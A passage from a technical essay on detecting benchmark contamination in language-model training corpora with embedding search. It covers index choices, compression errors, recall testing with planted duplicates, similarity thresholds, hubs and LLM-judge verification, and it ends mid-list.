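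Embedding all of the pretraining data instead of a 1% sample would take roughly 100 times as long, about 38,000 GPU-hours, or more than six months on eight GPUs. The vectors would take up nearly 290 TB.

Spiesberger and colleagues list the main pretraining mix as 6.0 TB, but this is probably a token count with the wrong unit. One percent of 6.0 TB is 60 GB, and adding the sample of the second pretraining mix and the post-training data gives only about 67 GB, not 260 GB. Divided among 350 million texts, 67 GB would leave 191 bytes for each, which is too short for chunks of at least 50 tokens. The dataset's name, Dolma3_6T-mix, suggests that the 6 stands for trillions of tokens. Six trillion tokens at four bytes each are 24 TB, and 1% of that is 240 GB, which brings the total to about 247 GB. The mix is therefore probably about four times as large as listed.

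### Is a full search too expensive?

In the conference talk *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) imagines that a court orders a developer to hand over 10 trillion tokens of training data, and a writer has to find out whether an article is among them. Liu dismisses embedding similarity as "too expensive (trillions of tokens)". Liu's objection is reasonable for the writer, since processing 10 trillion tokens at the speed of the Olmo 3 audit would take about 59,000 GPU-hours.

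The compute required is a weaker objection to embedding a whole corpus when it comes from the developer who trained a model on that corpus. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and embedding takes about two. Embedding a corpus with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about a third of the compute needed to train a model of the same size on it once. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on that corpus would take about 150 times as much compute as the embedding.

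A smaller embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters, would also need only about a thirteenth of the operations, reducing the time to embed the full Olmo 3 corpus to around 3,000 GPU-hours. The auditor could use it to pick a few thousand candidates per test item, then embed only those with the larger model. But the larger model can't find duplicates the smaller one left out, so the saving is only worthwhile if the smaller model ranks most duplicates high enough to be among the candidates.

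Yauney and colleagues ran exact searches of C4 and the Pile using embeddings from a small model. They represented each document as one 768-entry vector, so the matrix for C4 had 365,049,127 rows. For each test example, they multiplied the corpus matrix by the example's vector. On a distributed database, this took 74 seconds per example for C4 and 90 seconds for the Pile. At that speed, 1,000 examples take about 21 hours on C4. Yauney and colleagues say they limited the number of benchmarks partly because of the computing time. Processing the examples in one large batch would have reduced it, because each document vector would need to be read only once.

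Yauney and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the maximum and the mean similarity of 1,000 neighbours, so either works about equally well for studying general similarity. Whole-document vectors are poorly suited to an audit, however. The researchers note that an exact match has a cosine of 1, but this is true only when the document contains nothing besides the test item.

### Approximate search

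For a single audit, the auditor can delete each batch of vectors after comparing it with the test items. A developer who wants to check new benchmarks every month can store the vectors to avoid embedding the corpus again each time. An index, a data structure that directs each query to a small part of the collection, makes the stored vectors faster to search.

Faiss, a software library that Meta released in 2017, contains most of the common types of index. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) explains the choices between them. Exact methods that skip comparisons give no speed-up for vectors with many dimensions, so searching these vectors faster means accepting some errors.

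**Inverted lists.** The index first sorts the N vectors into K clusters and stores a list of the vectors in each. A query is compared with the K cluster centres, and then only with the vectors in the P closest clusters. If the clusters are equally large, the number of comparisons is

$$K+P\cdot\frac{N}{K}$$

which is smallest when K = √(PN). For 350 million vectors and P = 256, that gives about 300,000 clusters with some 1,170 vectors each. A query then needs about 600,000 comparisons instead of 350 million. Real clusters differ in size, which raises the number.

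The saving grows with the corpus. In tests on up to a billion image vectors, Douze and colleagues found that search time grew roughly as N^0.34 when the index had to return the true nearest neighbour 90% of the time, and as N^0.45 for 99%. A corpus 100 times larger would then take about five times as long to search at 90% and eight times as long at 99%, rather than 100 times.

In a search using inverted lists, a verbatim copy with the same vector as the test item is always in the first list searched, because both have the same closest cluster centre. A reworded duplicate, or a copy diluted by surrounding text, may fall just inside a neighbouring cluster that the search skips. Inverted lists are therefore most likely to miss the duplicates that string matching also misses, which are the main reason for using embeddings.

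**Product quantisation** compresses the vectors. The auditor cuts each vector of 4,096 entries into 64 pieces of 64 entries. For each of the 64 positions, a clustering algorithm finds 256 typical pieces. The index then replaces each piece with the number of the most similar typical piece, which fits in one byte. A vector shrinks from 8,192 bytes to 64, and the whole collection from 2.9 TB to about 22 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary workstation.

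Comparisons also become faster. For each test item, the search computes 16,384 values by taking the dot product of each piece with the 256 typical pieces for its position. The approximate score of any chunk is the sum of 64 of these values, one for each byte in its code. The test item stays uncompressed, which makes the scores more accurate.

| Storage per vector | Bytes | 1% sample (350 million vectors) | Full corpus (about 35 billion) |
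|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit entries | 16,384 | 5.7 TB | 573 TB |
| 16-bit entries | 8,192 | 2.9 TB | 287 TB |
| 8-bit entries | 4,096 | 1.4 TB | 143 TB |
| 1 bit per entry | 512 | 179 GB | 18 TB |
| Product quantisation, 64 pieces | 64 | 22 GB | 2.2 TB |

A graph index links each vector to some of its neighbours and to a few vectors further away. The search starts at one vector and follows links towards the query, keeping a list of the most promising vectors to try next. More steps give better results but take longer. Graphs are fast, but the links need memory. With 64 four-byte links per vector, the links for 350 million vectors would take up 90 GB, four times as much as the compressed vectors themselves. Douze and colleagues recommend graphs mainly for collections of under a million vectors. Above 10 million, build time usually becomes the limit, and when even the vectors have to be compressed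 to fit in memory, they consider inverted lists the only option. Inverted lists with product quantisation are therefore the natural choice for a corpus-wide audit.

Olmo 3's post-training data is small enough to search exactly in seconds. It has about 2.4 million prompts and preference pairs, and storing one vector for each would take about 20 GB.

### Indexes of very large collections

Indexes can handle far more vectors than a contamination check needs. Douze and colleagues describe one with 1.5 trillion vectors, about 40 times as many as the full Olmo 3 corpus would produce. It answers a query in about a second using 20 servers. It stores each vector in 54 bytes, but its vectors have only 144 entries, and compressing 4,096 entries to a similar size loses more detail.

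The Pile also has an index, which *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) uses to briefly train a language model on the nearest neighbours of each test input before the model answers. The researchers embedded the Pile's training set of about 210 million sequences with a model of 355 million parameters. A query took 1.35 seconds on average, including embedding. The nearest neighbours kept getting closer as the researchers added more of the Pile to the index, so an s_max measured on part of a corpus can be well below the value for all of it.

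Retrieval this fast needs a lot of hardware. *Reproducibility Report* (2025), an attempt to repeat the work, describes the original system as using 30 servers with 7.68 TB of memory in total, more than most academic groups can get. Retrieval took three times as long in the repeat. But an audit doesn't need answers as quickly, because all its queries are known in advance. Faiss can load an index one part at a time and run the whole batch of queries against each part, so a single machine with a large disk may be enough.

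Singh and colleagues tried a quantised search for contamination in a small pilot. They embedded part of a pretraining corpus and used product quantisation to group the vectors by their codes, much as an n-gram check groups texts by shared runs of words. The search could find similar passages but missed too many, and the main study used only text-based methods. They give no recall figures, so it's unclear whether the compression, the grouping or the embedding model caused the misses. Their result is a reason to test a quantised search before relying on it, but not much evidence against the method in general.

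### Errors in compressed scores

A small example shows how compression distorts a score. Take a test item at (0.6, 0.8) and two passages at (0, 1) and (0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1. The true cosines are 0.80 and 0.94. Now suppose the index can store only the values 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 for each entry. Both passages become (0.2, 1.0), and both get the score

$$0.6\times 0.2+0.8\times 1.0=0.92$$

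The first score is too high and the second too low, so the index's scores no longer show which passage is closer. If the auditor used a threshold of 0.90, they would wrongly flag the first passage.

The remedy is to use compressed scores only for making a shortlist, for instance of 1,000 chunks per item, and then to calculate the cosines again with the full vectors. If C is the shortlist and D the whole corpus, the maximum after this step is

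$$\max_{x\in C}\cos(t,x)\;\leq\;\max_{x\in D}\cos(t,x)=s_{\max}(t)$$

because every chunk in C is also in D. An approximate search with rescoring can therefore report a value that is too low, but never one that is too high. The same holds for the mean of the k nearest neighbours. A high score is as trustworthy as in an exact search, while a low one may mean only that the index missed the closest chunk.

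The auditor can keep the 22 GB of codes and the original text instead of 2.9 TB of full vectors, and embed the shortlisted chunks again for rescoring. With 1,000 candidates for each of 1,000 items, that means embedding a million chunks, which would take a little over one GPU-hour at the speed of the Olmo 3 audit.

### Measuring recall with planted duplicates

The usual measure of an index is its recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours it returns. For a shortlist of 1,000, Douze and colleagues suggest measuring how often the list includes the single nearest neighbour, even if nobody will read the whole list. The auditor measures this by running an exact search for a few hundred items and comparing the results with the index's.

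Published recall figures are a poor substitute for measuring recall on the audit's own data. In the Faiss tests, the queries came from the same kind of data as the stored vectors. An audit compares exam questions and coding tasks with chunks of web pages, and an index that did well in those tests may work less well when the queries and stored text differ in kind.

Recall against an exact search also says nothing about duplicates that the embedding model itself places too far away. To measure both kinds of loss, the auditor can plant duplicates in the corpus and count how many come back:

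1. Choose a few hundred test items and make several versions of each, such as a verbatim copy, a rewording and a translation. The pairs used for choosing the embedding model can serve again.
2. Insert the versions into ordinary training documents before cutting them into chunks, and record where they are. Some should be alone in a short document and others in the middle of a long page.
3. Run the full search with the settings planned for the audit.
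4. For each type of duplicate, count how many planted chunks appear among the item's top k results. Do this for both the exact and the approximate search.
5. Remove the planted chunks before calculating any results for the benchmark.

Here is an invented example with 100 duplicates of each type and k = 100.

| Planted duplicate | Found by exact search | Found by approximate search |
|---|---|---|
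| Verbatim, alone in its chunk | 100 | 100 |
| Verbatim, inside a long page | 90 | 84 |
| Reworded | 92 | 85 |
| Translated | 70 | 56 |

The approximate search finds 81% of all duplicates, but only 56 of the 100 translations. The exact search finds 70 of the translations, so the embedding model or the chunking causes 30 of the misses, and the index causes the other 14. Searching more inverted lists could recover some of the 14, but finding the other 30 would require a different embedding model, shorter chunks or a longer list of results.

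A hundred duplicates per type give only a rough estimate of recall. If the search finds 85 of them, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Even if it finds all 100, its true recall could be as low as 97%.

The test also has to run on a corpus as large as the one being audited. Suppose that in a 1% sample, 49 chunks score higher than a planted duplicate, so the duplicate appears in a list of the top 100. In the full corpus, about 4,900 chunks would score higher, and a top-100 list would miss it. An auditor who can only test on a 1% sample should therefore multiply each duplicate's rank by 100 and check whether it would still make the list.

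## Setting a threshold that separates duplicates from shared topics

Every test item has a nearest neighbour in the corpus, even if it has no duplicate. Some neighbours score high only because they are about the same subject. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched popular post-training datasets for benchmark questions. One match paired the question "How do you prevent SQL injection?" with a request for a short article on checking user input. A model could learn something relevant from the article, but the request isn't the same question. For ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, Spiesberger and colleagues found that most high-scoring matches, apart from actual copies, were far easier puzzles of the same kind.

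The same cosine similarity can mean different things in different embedding models. According to *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), 0.71 already indicates a strong match in BGE-small. E5-small gives most pairs of distinct texts a score near 0.85 and needs a threshold of about 0.92.

### Maximum, mean and count

Besides the maximum similarity s_max and the k-nearest-neighbour similarity s_k, an auditor can count the passages above a threshold τ:

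$$c_\tau(t)=\#\{x\in D:\cos(t,x)\geq\tau\}$$

In the earlier example, item A has scores of 0.97, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47, and item B has scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77.

| Statistic | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Mean of the five nearest | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Count at 0.75 or above | 1 | 5 |
| Count at 0.90 or above | 1 | 0 |

The maximum similarity picks out A, but it depends on a single passage, which may not be the duplicate. In the Olmo 3 audit, the top match was a real duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, and many of the other problems had a duplicate further down the list of matches.

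A single copy has little effect on the mean, but a large gap between the maximum and the mean, like A's 0.38, suggests that one passage is unusually similar. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a question with 500 copies in the corpus would also have a small gap.

The count can distinguish one copy from 500, and it shows how many pairs someone would have to read. It doesn't show how far above the threshold the passages are, and a small change in the threshold can change it sharply, as it does for B. The count also grows roughly in proportion to the size of the corpus, and reposts of the same page inflate it unless the auditor removes them first.

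### The maximum grows with the corpus

To see how much the maximum rises with corpus size when nothing leaks, suppose that the corpus consists of N passages whose embeddings point in random directions in d dimensions. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, give the probability that one such passage has a cosine above c with a given query. It equals the share of a sphere's surface that lies in a cap around the query:

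$$p(c)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,I_{1-c^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2},\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\approx(1-c^2)^{(d-1)/2}$$

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, and the expression on the right is a rough approximation. On average, N·p(c) passages score above c, so the highest score should be near the point where N·p(c) = 1. Solving for c gives

$$s_{\max}\approx\sqrt{1-N^{-2/(d-1)}}$$

With d = 50, the maximum rises from about 0.66 at a million passages to 0.76 at a billion. The exact formula gives slightly lower values, 0.61 and 0.72, but a similar increase. The table also includes the sizes of the Olmo 3 sample (350 million texts) and the full corpus (about 35 billion).

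| Dimensions | 1 million | 350 million | 1 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Text isn't random, so d stands for an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the passages vary, which is much smaller than the number of entries in the vector. With 4,096 random dimensions, the maximum similarity at a billion passages would be only 0.10. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR, the murder-mystery benchmark, and the highest similarity they found for it was about 0.4. The formula gives that value for about 230 dimensions. A crowded topic such as beginners' Python presumably has fewer effective dimensions.

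Reimers and Gurevych also measured the effect with a real embedding model. They built an index from the correct passages for 6,980 search queries and added random strings of letters and spaces. At least one string outranked the correct passage for 2.1% of queries with 100,000 strings, and for 7.0% with 100 million. BM25, a word-matching method, never ranked a random string above the correct passage. Shortening the vectors from 768 entries to 128 raised the 7.0% error rate only to 8.1%. The errors far exceeded what the formula predicts, which suggests that the embeddings fill only a small part of the available space. A newer model might do better than this 2020 model, but the maximum similarity would still rise as the corpus grows.

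A threshold that works on a sample may therefore be too low for the full corpus. In the 50-dimensional example, a typical test item without a duplicate has a highest similarity below 0.77 in the 1% sample but above 0.77 in the full corpus.

Comparisons between corpora have the same problem. To compare a post-training set of two million prompts with 350 million pretraining chunks, the auditor should draw several random samples of two million chunks from the larger collection and calculate s_max on each sample. The prompts and chunks should also be similar in length.

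If the smaller corpus has the higher maximum even without this correction, size can't be the reason. For example, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared test images with LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million web images, and with the far smaller training set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos. ImageNet's validation images were closer to the ImageNet training set, which contained near duplicates of 2.67% of them, compared with 0.14% for LAION-400M.

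They describe another way to make a large corpus comparable to a small one. For each test item, they delete everything in the large corpus that is closer to it than its nearest neighbour in the small corpus. This is useful for studying what the deleted data contributed to a model, but it would remove the duplicates that a contamination check is meant to find.

### Control items

Even when corpus sizes are equal, the auditor needs control items to estimate what score an item would get if it had not leaked. These are questions written after the developer collected the training data, and they should match the benchmark in subject, length and style. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) recommends such controls for a different contamination test, in which a model has to complete a question from its opening words. It also recommends reporting the share of controls that the test flags alongside the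 share of benchmark items it flags.

Suppose a similarity threshold flags 12% of a benchmark and 9% of the controls. If it flags every leaked item, and clean benchmark items behave like the controls, the leaked share x satisfies

$$0.12=x+(1-x)\times 0.09$$

so x is about 3.3%, far below the 12% that the audit would otherwise report. Even this small figure needs many controls. With 100 of them, the margin of error on the 9% is nearly 6 percentage points, and the excess could easily be chance. With 1,000 it is just under 2 points.

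Control items can have semantic duplicates in the corpus even though they can't have leaked. Someone who writes a new Python exercise today may ask for a function that flattens a list, and the corpus already contains many such exercises. The excess of test-item matches over control matches is therefore an estimate of leakage alone. An auditor who also counts independently written duplicates as contamination has to read the controls' matches and treat only the non-duplicates as false alarms.

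### Thresholds in use

The right threshold can vary between subjects in the same benchmark, even with a single embedding model. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between questions within the same MMLU subject and found that the distributions differed greatly from one subject to another. A threshold of 0.8 suits abstract algebra, where different questions often resemble each other, but misses reworded questions in sociology. Lowering it to 0.4 produces many false matches in abstract algebra.

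Most published thresholds are single round numbers. Lee and colleagues used 0.80 to find questions to review in Open-Platypus. *OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for generating training data, used 0.85. *GSM-SEM* (2026) also used 0.85, to remove near duplicates from generated maths questions. It calls this value "widely recognized" and cites work from 2003 and 2011 in support, but a threshold from that period can't account for the scale of a modern embedding model's similarity scores.

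| Cosine threshold | Embedding model | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.95, later 0.80 to 0.95 | A Sentence Transformers model | Find benchmark items in post-training data | Weerawardhena and colleagues |
| 0.80 | UniXcoder, a code model | Find duplicate code, as a baseline | Spiesberger and colleagues |
| 0.85 | NV-Embed-v2 | Remove validation examples that resemble test items | Fan and colleagues |

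Weerawardhena and colleagues raised their lower limit to 0.80 because texts about security resemble each other by default. They set an upper limit of 0.95 because string matching should already catch anything above it. But a light rewording can score above 0.95 and still break up the long runs of words that string matching needs, so both methods can miss it. The upper limit also makes the embedding results hard to interpret on their own. One training set, Primus-Reasoning, was openly built from a benchmark on cyber threats. For that benchmark's multiple-choice questions, exact matching flagged 33.4%, while the similarity band from 0.80 to 0.95 flagged only 13.5%.

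### Thresholds from unrelated text

Instead of choosing a round number, an auditor can measure how similar unrelated texts are and set the threshold above that. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of defences against copyright violations by language models, does this with 500 protected passages and 500 neutral ones. Their cosines, from the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, have a mean of about 0.33 and a standard deviation of about 0.095. If they follow a normal distribution, one in 1,000 should exceed

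$$0.33+3.09\times 0.095\approx 0.62$$

The benchmark uses a threshold of 0.625, set for a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. That rate is reasonable for comparing a model's output with a few passages, but not for searching a corpus. Among 350 million chunks, it would flag 350,000 unrelated ones for every test item. Under the same formula, a rate of one in a billion requires a threshold of 0.90. But 250,000 pairs are too few to verify that rate, and the scores may not follow a normal curve that far into the tail. Even on the calibration data, the false-positive rate was as high as 0.4%, not the intended 0.1%.

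Random pairs are also the wrong comparison for s_max because it is the highest of millions of scores. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) instead drew 5,000 images from a corpus of 1.85 million medical figures and measured each one's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the rest of the corpus. They set the threshold so that only 1% of these similarities exceeded it. This gave cosine thresholds of 0.982 and 0.985 for the two embedding models they tested.

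With both models set to the same 1%, the first flagged 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, a benchmark of questions about medical images, and the second flagged 4.2%. Each flagged at most 0.9% of a control benchmark of radiology images and none of 2,000 paintings. The radiology result is more useful because few thresholds would flag a painting as a duplicate of an X-ray.

Xu and colleagues looked at all 20 flagged SLAKE images and found that they showed the same kind of scan from the same angle as the corpus images, but of different patients, with at most one unclear case. The flagged images resembled the corpus more than the controls did, but they weren't duplicates.

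Web corpora contain many copies, so the auditor should remove repeated passages before applying this method to text. If more than 1% of the sampled passages have a verbatim copy elsewhere in the corpus, the threshold becomes 1.0 and the check finds only exact duplicates.

### Thresholds from labelled pairs

A more direct approach is to label some matches and see which scores the duplicates get. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of contamination in fact-checking benchmarks, had two annotators label 180 claims as contaminated or not. It then tried thresholds from 0 to 1 and chose 0.6 based on agreement with the labels.

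Spiesberger and colleagues did this on a much larger scale, with 128,408 pairs of a test item and a training text that an LLM judge had labelled. They sorted the pairs into 30 bands by cosine similarity and calculated the share of duplicates in each.

| Cosine similarity | Share of pairs that are duplicates |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.35 | Under 1% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Rises steeply |
| Above 0.8 | 60% to 85% |

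They suggest a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, in the middle of the rise. This makes sense for choosing pairs to send to a judge, but it is a poor basis for declaring items contaminated, because even among pairs with similarity above 0.8, 15% to 40% were not duplicates.

Another audit can't simply reuse the curve. The curve combines every training stage of Olmo 3, and its pairs come only from the 0.1% of training texts closest to each item. It also depends on how common duplicates are. If the corpus contained ten times as many texts on the same topics but no more duplicates, the share of duplicates at every score would fall, even with the same embedding model.

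### The base-rate problem

How common duplicates are matters more than almost anything else for the reliability of a flag. Let π be the share of pairs that are duplicates, r the recall and f the share of non-duplicates that the check wrongly flags. The precision is then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose the check has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one pair in 10,000 is a duplicate. A million pairs then include 100 duplicates, of which the check flags 99. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 pairs, which adds 9,999 false positives. Of the 10,098 flagged pairs, 99 are duplicates, or about 1 in 100. On a balanced test like the one Yang and colleagues used, the same check would have an F1 of 0.99.

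| Share of pairs that are duplicates | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (balanced test) | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of duplicates.

That share is hard to estimate for real corpora. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 40% of the MBPP matches in the top 0.1% were duplicates, and concluded that an item has about four duplicates per 10,000 training texts. For 350 million texts, that would be 140,000 duplicates of each item. They also report finding tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP item, which is fewer than one in three million texts, but they labelled at most a few hundred matches per item and so could not have found many more. The 40% may also be too high for the corpus as a whole if it gives small post-training sets as much weight as the much larger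 pretraining set.

Weerawardhena and colleagues used an LLM judge to check the matches from their similarity search, and their audit shows how much precision can vary. The percentages in the two middle columns are shares of each benchmark's items.

| Benchmark and training set | Flagged by similarity | Confirmed by the judge | Confirmed share of flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K in OpenOrca | 90.6% | 0.8% | 1% |
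| CyberMetric-500 in Tülu 3 | 28.0% | 0.6% | 2% |
| HumanEval in Tülu 3 | 100% | 46.3% | 46% |
| MATH in Open-Platypus | 99.8% | 91.0% | 91% |

Open-Platypus includes questions from MATH, so nearly every flag there was correct. In OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, the same method flagged nine in ten GSM8K questions, and almost all of those flags were wrong. The judge read only a subset of the matches, so the confirmed shares may be somewhat low, but that probably doesn't explain a difference between 1% and 91%.

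### Hubs

Some false alarms come from hubs, a few passages that are close to a great many test items. Passages that are hardly ever a neighbour of any item are called antihubs. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes software for measuring the problem, explains that both become more common as the number of dimensions grows. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) found many hubs even in text embeddings from models trained on large amounts of data. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) examined a video search in which a few videos came up extremely often and others never did.

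The auditor can find hubs by grouping the results by passage and counting how many test items have each passage among their k nearest, since hubs are easy to miss in separate lists for each item. With 1,000 items and k = 100, the lists have 100,000 entries in total. If a generic page of practice problems appears in 400 of the lists, it has raised s_k for those 400 items and may have pushed a real duplicate off some of the lists.

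*Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of descriptions of piano performances, summarizes these counts by their skewness and by the share of places that would have to be reassigned for every text to appear equally often. The second measure is of little use in a corpus audit. With 350 million passages and 100,000 places, nearly all passages have a count of zero, so the measure is always close to 100%.

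The auditor should read the passages that match the most test items before discarding them, because a chunk that contains twenty leaked questions, which the audit is meant to find, is also close to many items.

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven methods for reducing the influence of hubs. One of them, cross-domain similarity local scaling, replaces the cosine with

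$$2\cos(t,x)-s_k(t)-r_k(x)$$

where r_k(x) is the passage's mean cosine with its k nearest test items. Suppose an item has an s_k of 0.70. A hub with a cosine of 0.78 and an r_k of 0.76 gets a corrected score of 0.10. A duplicate with a cosine of 0.74 and an r_k of 0.50 gets 0.28 and moves ahead of the hub. An exact search can calculate r_k cheaply, because it already compares every passage with every item.

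The correction would also lower the ranking of the chunk with twenty leaked questions. In the piano study, a different correction made the results worse for lists shorter than the neighbourhood size it used. Adding the top matches by corrected score to the original list is safer than replacing the list with them.

### A calibration procedure

An auditor can combine control items with labelled pairs to set a threshold for a particular audit:

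1. Fix the embedding model, its instruction, the chunk length and the corpus, and keep one copy of each distinct chunk. Changing any of these requires a new calibration.
2. Collect several hundred control items and search for them with exactly the same settings as for the benchmark.
3. Plot s_max for the benchmark and the controls, separately for each subject. Use the value that 5% of the controls exceed as a provisional threshold.
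4. Check the most frequent passages for hubs.
5. Sort the benchmark's pairs into bands by similarity, including some bands below the provisional threshold. Draw a random sample from each band and have someone label the pairs without seeing their scores.
6. Multiply the share of duplicates in each sample by the number of pairs in the band, and use the totals to estimate the precision and recall of each possible threshold.
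7. Choose a low threshold if a judge will read the flagged pairs, and a high one if nobody will. Report the results for the controls and for slightly higher and lower thresholds too.

Here is an invented example of steps 5 and 6, with 100 labelled pairs per band.

| Cosine similarity | Pairs in the band | Duplicates among 100 labelled | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and above | 400 | 70 | 280 |
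| 0.70 to 0.80 | 4,000 | 20 | 800 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 60,000 | 1 | 600 |

A threshold of 0.80 has a precision of 70% but finds only 17% of the estimated 1,680 duplicates. Lowering it to 0.70 reduces the precision to 25% and raises the share found to 64%. At 0.60, someone would have to read 64,400 pairs, of which fewer than 3% are duplicates.

The recall figures are much less certain than the precision figures, because the estimate of 600 duplicates in the lowest band is extrapolated from a single labelled pair. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 3,300, so a threshold of 0.70 might find anything from 25% to 99% of the duplicates. Labelling another thousand pairs from that band would narrow the range far more than labelling the remaining 300 pairs at the top.

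## Verifying the closest matches and counting leaked items

Even a well-chosen similarity threshold returns both duplicates and texts that merely share a topic, so careful auditors use similarity only to choose which pairs a person or an LLM judge will read. The final count of leaked items depends most on what the judge counts as a duplicate, but also on how many pairs the judge reads and how often the judge is wrong.

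### Retrieving and judging

Yang and colleagues published this two-stage method in 2023 as the "LLM decontaminator". For each test item, they showed GPT-4 the k nearest training passages one at a time and asked whether each was a rewording of the item.

The embedding search makes judging practical by limiting it to the k closest training files for each problem. Comparing all 164 HumanEval problems with 500,000 training files would take 82 million calls to the judge. With k = 1 it takes 164 calls, and with k = 100 it takes 16,400.

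A duplicate counts only if the search retrieves it and the judge recognises it, so

$$\text{recall of the audit}=\text{recall of the search}\times\text{recall of the judge}$$

If the search finds 85% of the duplicates and the judge recognises 90% of those, the audit finds 77%.

GPT-4 did well on the constructed pairs described earlier. It was the only method without false positives, though the non-duplicates were random pairs, which are easy to reject. Its lowest F1 score was 0.94, on reworded sociology questions. With a precision of 1, recall equals F1/(2 − F1), so GPT-4 missed about 11 of the 100 rewordings.

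Yang and colleagues then searched several public training sets. Their results are now mostly of historical interest because current models train on different, much larger corpora.

| Training data | Examples searched | Benchmark | Items with a match | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB subset) | 500,000 | HumanEval | 31 of 164 | 18.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
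| RedPajama (16 GB subset) | 1,625,000 | HumanEval | 14 of 164 | 8.5% |
| MathInstruct | 262,000 | MATH | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | MATH | 79 of 5,000 | 1.6% |
| FLAN (subset with worked reasoning) | 184,000 | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 | 0.5% |

The Stack and RedPajama figures come from small subsets, so the full corpora probably contain more leaked items. The MATH row shows that a benchmark's official training set can contaminate its test set. A developer who trains on the MATH training set, as the rules allow, also trains on rewordings of 79 test questions.

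One exercise in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic dataset written by an OpenAI model, asks for the sum of all numbers from 1 to n, and so does a HumanEval problem. The model may have reproduced the HumanEval problem from its training data, or it may just have written a very common exercise.

### Match types in the Olmo 3 audit

Spiesberger and colleagues used a more detailed scheme in their audit of Olmo 3. Their judge assigned each pair a match type, and three of the types counted as duplicates.

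| Match type | Relation between the two tasks | Duplicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The passage repeats the test item almost word for word | Yes |
| Equivalent | Both describe the same task in different words | Yes |
| Subset | The test item is a special case or a component of the training task | Yes |
| Superset | The training task solves only part of the test item | No |
| Related (CodeForces only) | They share a technique, but the training task does not cover the test item | No |
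| Unrelated | They have no algorithm in common | No |

"Subset" and "superset" describe the test item relative to the training passage. For example, one MBPP item requires checking whether two lists have an element in common, and its match requires listing all the common elements. Anyone who can produce that list can solve the test item by checking whether the list is empty, so the pair is a subset match.

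For MBPP, the judge's instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions, so a duplicate can include a solution that would fail the test. For example, one MBPP item is about sorting a dictionary by value, and its match contains a Chinese comment describing the same task. The code below the comment sorts in ascending order, but the reference solution sorts in descending order.

Spiesberger and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label a sample of pairs, and trained a smaller model for each benchmark on about 13,000 of these labels. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged as duplicates. On held-out pairs, the small models found 83.6% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 89.3% for MBPP, with three false positives each. These figures presumably measure agreement with Gemini's labels, so they wouldn't reveal mistakes that Gemini makes consistently.

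The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to compare Gemini's judgments with human ones. Their error tables show how often Gemini classified each type of pair as a duplicate.

| Type according to people | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 100% |
| Equivalent | 100% | 96.5% |
| Subset | 69.6% | 83.5% |
| Superset | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Related | 0% | not used |
| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

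Gemini missed 30.4% of the subset pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP, and it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any type of non-duplicate. These rates are rough because each type had only about 20 pairs, except that MBPP had just one exact pair. The 30.4% is 7 of 23 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 50%.

Gemini labelled every pair ten times, and its answers were fairly consistent. Agreement among its labels was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, it often confused exact and equivalent matches, and it labelled as exact 61% of the CodeForces pairs that people had called equivalent. This doesn't affect coverage, because both types count, but it makes Gemini's "exact" label poor evidence of leakage. Comparing the two strings directly is more reliable.

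### How judge errors change the count

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from their error tables that the judge's mistakes make duplicates look rarer than they are. For MBPP, whether this is true depends on how many of the pairs are duplicates.

- If 400 are duplicates, it misses 66 and wrongly accepts 27, so it counts 361.
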